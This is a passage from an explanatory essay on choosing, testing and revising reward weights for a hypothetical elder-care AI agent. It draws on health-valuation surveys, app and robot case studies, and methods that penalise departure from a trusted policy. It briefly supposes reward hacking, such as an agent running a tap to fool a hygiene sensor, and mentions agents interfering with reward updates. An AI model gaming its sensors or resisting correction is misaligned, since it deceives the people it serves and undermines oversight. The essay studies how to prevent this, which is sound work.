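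Every figure in the table comes from one AI judging another's conversations with a simulated patient. The judge in the final test, Claude Opus 4.7, came from a different company than the judge used in training, so the agent had not been trained to score well with that model. Six caregivers and four specialists also compared pairs of responses and preferred the full method to the alternatives. This panel was small and judged the quality of care, so the safety figures rest on the AI judge alone.

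The veto also lets the agent accept some risk of harm in return for better care. No amount of good care can cancel a violation within a single attempt, but the agent chooses how to behave before it knows how the conversation will go, and training averages over many attempts. Suppose a cautious style earns 1 point and is always safe. A bolder style earns 1.2 points when nothing goes wrong, but one attempt in a hundred ends in a violation, with a penalty of 10. The bolder style averages 0.99 × 1.2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, so training favours it. With a penalty of 30, it would average 0.89 and training would favour caution. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much risk training accepts for a given improvement in care.

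## How should the weights be chosen, tested and revised?

Someone has to choose both the weights in R and the penalty for a safety violation. The designer can do this alone, or ask experts, the person receiving care, or the public. A nurse knows what usually follows a drop in a health reading, but only the older person knows how much they value a quiet afternoon.

### Asking the public: the EQ-5D

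Health economists have a well-developed way of asking the public about weights. The EQ-5D is a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its newer version, people rate each from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. A "value set" turns each combination into one number. *Exploring the relationship between condition severity and health-related quality of life*, a European study of haemophilia, explains the scale: 1 is perfect health, 0 is equivalent to being dead, and some states fall below 0.

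Most value sets come from a representative sample of a country's population, according to *Moderate and Stable Pain Reductions as a Result of Interdisciplinary Pain Rehabilitation*, a Swedish study. Interviewers commonly use time trade-off questions, which ask people to compare ten years in some state of health, followed by death, with fewer years in full health. If someone finds ten years in the state and six healthy years equally good, the state is worth 6/10 = 0.6 to them. For a state that seems worse than death, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in that state. Someone who finds four healthy years as good as all twenty values the state at (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6.

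Researchers ask people to value only some of the 3,125 states, then fit a formula that starts at 1 and deducts an amount for each problem. *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol* gives these deductions, estimated from 492 people's answers.

| Dimension | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or discomfort | 0.082 | 0.138 | 0.580 | 0.798 |
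| Mobility | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.245 | 0.376 |
| Self-care | 0.068 | 0.110 | 0.240 | 0.354 |
| Usual activities | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.243 | 0.306 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.050 | 0.127 | 0.235 | 0.282 |

A person with moderate pain, slight trouble with self-care and severe anxiety scores 1 − 0.138 − 0.068 − 0.235 = 0.559. Like R, this score is a sum across dimensions, but the steps within a dimension are unequal. Moving from moderate to severe pain lowers the score by 0.442, while moving from none to slight lowers it by 0.082. An agent that used these values would accept extreme anxiety in someone who had none, a loss of 0.282, if that reduced severe pain to moderate.

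The numbers differ a good deal between countries. For someone with extreme problems on every dimension, the Ugandan formula gives 1 − 2.116 = −1.116. The German one gives −0.661, according to *Changes in patient-reported outcomes (PROs) and fecal calprotectin levels*, an Austrian study that used the German values because Austria had none. *Factors Influencing Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Spinocerebellar Ataxia* found significant differences between the English and German values for an older version of the questionnaire, especially for anxiety, and switched to a European value set. *In varietate concordia* found value sets for the newer version in only 13 of the 27 EU countries, so many studies have to borrow another country's. Within Uganda, by contrast, adding back the 53 people the researchers had excluded changes no deduction by more than 0.016.

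A designer could not simply copy such values into R. The EQ-5D has no dimension for company, and its self-care question is about whether people can wash and dress themselves, which a bathroom sensor doesn't detect. A national average may also suit a particular person badly. However, the care agent can't influence that average, whereas a person's stated priorities may, after months with the agent, partly reflect what it has encouraged. It would be safer to ask the person before the agent arrives, and to have someone other than the agent ask again later.

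### Learning several sets of weights

Weights can be chosen for groups of people with similar preferences, rather than for everybody at once or for each person separately. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people roughly agree on what each value means but disagree about its importance. Each person compares pairs of behaviour records, reporting which record better serves each value and which one they prefer overall. From these comparisons, the algorithm learns a shared score for each value, groups people with similar preferences, and finds a set of weights and trains a policy for each group.

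To learn from the answers, the algorithm assumes that someone with reward R prefers record A to record B with probability

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

and adjusts the scores and weights until these probabilities fit. While the policies are training, it keeps asking people about the behaviour that those policies produce.

In one test, 15 simulated firefighters shared five sets of weights on professional practice and on saving lives at all costs. The algorithm usually found four groups and predicted about 97 per cent of the preferences in comparisons it had not trained on. In a driving task, 28 simulated people shared 14 sets of weights on arrival, safety and comfort. The algorithm described them with four to six groups and predicted 91 per cent.

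An earlier version, which learned only from a fixed batch of comparisons, predicted over 91 per cent of the firefighters' preferences, but the policies trained on its rewards performed badly. A reward function can therefore predict most of people's stated preferences and still fail once an agent optimises it. The weights may not have been at fault, because the earlier version had also learned the scores for each value.

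The simulated people answered far more questions than an older person would tolerate, with each firefighter giving 300 answers before policy training even began. Each group's reward is also a weighted sum with fixed weights, so it couldn't represent someone who wants visitors when well and quiet when ill. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest context-dependent weights as future work.

### A reward for brushing teeth

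Oralytics is a phone app that sends messages encouraging people to brush their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* how they designed the reward for its learning algorithm before the first clinical trial. They planned for about 72 people to use the app for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before each person's usual brushing time, the algorithm would decide whether to send a message.

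The aim is good brushing, which they measure after each decision as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The cap at 180 removes any reason to encourage people to brush for longer and longer.

Trella and colleagues believed that a message would never make the next brushing session worse, but that too many would lead people to ignore them. An agent that planned ahead could learn this from experience. They expected too little data for that, and the data would be noisy, so they chose a bandit algorithm, a simpler kind that considers only the immediate reward. On Q alone, it would have had no reason to hold back. They therefore rewarded it with Q − C, where C is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a message, C is the sum of two charges:

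- ξ₁, if the person has been brushing well and has recently received more than about half of the possible messages;
- ξ₂, if the person has recently received more than about 80 per cent of them, however well they brush.

"Recently" means within the past week, with later sessions weighted more heavily, and "well" means an average quality above 111 seconds. The penalty represents future harm, which a bandit algorithm ignores. An agent that already planned ahead would count that harm twice if its reward included the same penalty.

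To choose ξ₁ and ξ₂, the designers built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people. These people had never received messages, so the designers had to assume how users would respond. They also assumed that a user who got too many messages would respond less for at least a week. The response shrank to 80 per cent of its former strength in one version of the simulation, to 50 per cent in another, and to nothing in a third. The designers tried values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ from 0 to 180 and ran 100 simulated trials for each pair. They recorded the average brushing quality, and also the quality at the 25th percentile to avoid neglecting people who brushed badly.

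Setting both penalties to zero gave the worst result in every version and on both measures. Larger penalties worked better when the simulated users grew more tired of messages. When users tired only slightly, the best value of ξ₁ was zero, because good brushers still gained from the extra messages. The designers chose 100 for both as a compromise.

With these numbers, if someone brushes well and has been getting 60 per cent of the possible messages, another one is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds of good brushing. Above 80 per cent, the two penalties add up to 200, which is more than the maximum value of Q, so no message can be worth sending. Someone who brushes badly can get 60 per cent of the messages without a penalty.

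The simulation was bound to favour some cost, because simulated users tired of messages under exactly the conditions that triggered the costs. It could help the designers choose the size of the costs, but it couldn't show that real people become annoyed at those thresholds. The designers did judge every pair of costs by brushing quality alone. If they had used Q − C, lower costs would have looked better just because they subtracted less.

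### Weights set by hand

*Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* sets the weights in an exercise robot's reward by hand, at 0.8 for repetitions and 0.2 for moderate exertion. The designers put most of their effort into modelling patients. Thirty-three health professionals, mostly physiotherapists and occupational therapists, acted out patients of varying ability in 63 usable sessions with the robot. The designers built a simulated patient from these sessions and trained the robot on it.

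The simulation can't show whether a weight of 0.2 is enough to prevent injury, because simulated patients can't be driven past a safe limit, the danger the exertion term was supposed to prevent. A simulated patient never does more repetitions than the baseline for that day, however many the robot demands. Demanding more than the baseline therefore earns no extra reward for repetitions and loses reward for exertion. If the robot knew the baseline, asking for exactly that number would be best under any positive weights.

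The weights affect which way the robot errs when it is unsure of the baseline. Asking for too few repetitions lowers both terms, while asking for too many lowers only the exertion term. On simulated days when patients were struggling, the robot asked for an average of 0.3 to 1.1 repetitions too many, and exertion averaged 3.7 to 4.7, above the target of 3. A larger weight on exertion would probably have made the robot more cautious, but the designers report results for only one pair of weights. They measured their headline result, 13.8 points out of a possible 18 per session, with the robot's own reward, so it can't show whether the weights were right.

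### Testing the weights

The simplest test is to change the weights and see what the agent does. In the earlier example with six hours to allocate, raising mood's weight from 0.30 to 0.35 at contact's expense moves all six hours from contact to mood, so a designer unsure between those two values needs to find out which is right. But moving weight from contact to health never leads the agent to spend time on health. Even with all of contact's weight added to health's, for a total of 0.6, an hour on health would add 0.012 to R, while an hour on mood would add 0.015. Anyone worried about neglected health should look for a more effective exercise programme or a different formula.

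Retraining an agent for every set of weights takes a lot of computation, but value decomposition allows some tests without retraining. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns a separate estimate of the return for each reward component, and the weighted estimates add up to the usual total. A designer can then calculate how good the current policy is under other weights from the same estimates, though finding the best policy for those weights still takes more training.

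The separate estimates also show why an agent prefers one action to another. Suppose the care agent is choosing between chatter and a quiet evening, and has these weighted estimates.

| Component | Chatter | Quiet evening |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Mood | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Contact | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Hygiene | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 12.0 | 11.8 |

Health contributes the most to both totals but doesn't affect the choice. If the designer removes contact, the quiet evening wins by 10.2 to 9.9, but removing any other component leaves chatter ahead. MacGlashan and colleagues call a component's effect on the choice its influence. For actions that vary continuously, such as how hard a robot pushes with its leg, they measure influence by how much removing the component changes the direction in which training would adjust the action.

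In one example, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and loses reward for falling. Forward progress dominated its decisions except when it was about to fall into a pit or met an obstacle it couldn't pass. In those cases the penalty for falling dominated and the robot stood still, which suggested that it might need to explore more.

Learning several estimates is harder than learning one. Across eight simulated control tasks, a straightforward version of the method did clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm. After two corrections to the training procedure, it did slightly better overall, but its results varied more between runs. The method requires the reward to be a sum of its components, so it would not work in this form with a geometric mean or a minimum. It would show that mood drives a decision, but not whether the person is happy or has been pressed to give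 a high score.

To test the weights, the designer needs an outcome that is not in the reward, R. For example, a nurse who doesn't work with the agent could interview the person it serves every month, and the designer could check whether the interview score rises along with R. But if the designer tries many sets of weights and keeps whichever gives the best interview scores, the interview becomes a target as well, and part of the chosen set's advantage will be luck. A second outcome that plays no part in the tuning, such as a yearly assessment by a doctor, would help detect this.

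### Updating the reward as circumstances change

Even well-tested weights can become wrong as the agent changes the person's situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose first two theorems show how a fixed proxy can ruin whatever it leaves out, also work out when regular updates prevent this. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much the true value U rises per unit of resources C spent on attribute i. Their Theorem 3 concerns a proxy that contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the moment. Near the current state, any increase in that proxy is also an increase in the true value. If the designer updates the proxy before the agent leaves this region, the person keeps gaining. The guarantee runs out once the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy is as sensitive as those in it.

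The result holds only under three demanding conditions. First, the agent must be efficient, meaning that it gives up an unlisted attribute only to gain more of a listed one. Otherwise it could destroy a great deal of something for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Second, the agent must not interfere with updates. Third, it must change the world slowly compared with the time between updates. Facebook's corrections were far too slow to meet this third condition, since publishers adapted to its score within months and the company took years to fix the weights.

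Combining proxy updates with a ban on changing unlisted attributes gives a stronger result. If each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state. In the website example, the true value is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, so the scarcest attribute is always the most sensitive and the most plentiful is the least. If the site starts at (2, 4, 4, 8), the first new proxy must therefore contain the first and fourth attributes.

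| Update | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (2, 4, 4, 8) | 18 |
| 1 | First and fourth | (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) | 19.66 |
| 2 | First and second | (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 19.83 |
| 3 | Third and fourth | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Three updates reach the optimum, although no proxy covers more than two attributes. But at every step the designer has to know which attribute matters most and which matters least, including attributes that no sensor measures. For the care agent, somebody would have to notice that the person now has plenty of company but too little say in how they spend their day. Regular reviews with the person and their family could provide that knowledge, but would take time on an ongoing basis. The result is purely mathematical and has not been tested in a trial with people.

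### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to leave the reward unchanged and limit how far the agent can depart from behaviour people already trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan observe that designers choose proxies because they work for some familiar pattern of behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward in the situations a trusted base policy produces. For the care agent, the base policy could be the routine of a good human carer.

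The correlation limits how much damage optimisation can do. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy. The proxy can then be written as

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error is unrelated to the true reward under that policy. When the agent changes its behaviour, the average error can rise by at most √χ². Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the trusted one. Rearranging gives

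gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

so an agent that maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ² also raises a guaranteed minimum for the true gain. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be.

Suppose a good carer spends one day in ten on long conversations and the agent spends half its days on them, but behaves like the carer in every other respect. Then χ² is about 1.8. If the carer spent only one day in a hundred on them, χ² would be about 24. If the agent does something the carer never does, such as running the tap to fool the sensor, χ² is infinite. The penalty therefore rules out that trick, along with any helpful idea that no carer has tried.

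Companies that train language models on human feedback already use a similar penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the agent reaches each situation, because one different action can change the situations that follow. For example, an agent might act just as a carer would all day, except that it locks the front door. In their experiments on traffic, a pandemic, insulin and a chatbot, the new penalty prevented reward hacking and raised the true reward above that of the base policy.

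### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these. The worst case has an exact formula. On the rescaled units, with g for the gain in the proxy, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

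r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Take r = 0.6 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, so that g = 1.

| χ² | Minimum gain by the simpler formula | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.00 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

The exact formula gives a larger guaranteed improvement when the agent stays close to the trusted policy. But both guarantees always reach zero at the same point, so they identify the same policies as improvements and differ only in the minimum size of the improvement.

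A second version of the method suits composite rewards particularly well because it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known components whose weights are uncertain. The agent then maximises the true reward under the worst weights consistent with the correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng compared both versions with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues on five simulated tasks. The table shows the true reward for each method, where higher is better.

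| Task | Trusted policy | Penalty for departing from it | Worst case | Worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | Not tested |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | Not tested |

The plain penalty gave the best true reward on three tasks but, contrary to the original experiments, did worse than the trusted policy on the pandemic task. Preparing for the worst case beat the trusted policy on all five tasks, though usually by a little less than the plain penalty did on the tasks where the plain penalty worked. The comparison favours the plain penalty because its designers set its strength using the true reward, which a designer can't observe in practice.

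The worst-case scores are less reassuring. Because of the rescaling, the trusted policy scores 0 under every reward the method considers. In traffic, the agent trained for the worst case scored −268 in the worst case, which is far better than the plain penalty's −19,600 but worse than copying the trusted policy. The version with uncertain weights had positive worst-case scores, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, when the true reward used only components included in training. When the true reward contained a component missing from training, these scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so omitted variables remain a problem even for an agent trained to handle wrong weights.

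Results also depend heavily on the value of r that the designer assumes. In the traffic task, only two of the eight values from 0.1 to 0.8 (0.3 and 0.4) produced an agent that beat the trusted policy. In the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 worked, and the rest gave about a sixth of the trusted policy's reward or less. Liu, Sun and Zheng recommend starting with a moderate value if nothing is known.

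A designer could estimate r for the care agent before training by having a nurse rate 100 days of ordinary human care and correlating the ratings with R on the same days. If the correlation were 0.4, the margin of error would be about 0.16 either way, which is wide given how narrow the useful range was in traffic. The estimate would also treat the nurse's ratings as the true value, so it would leave out anything the nurse didn't notice.
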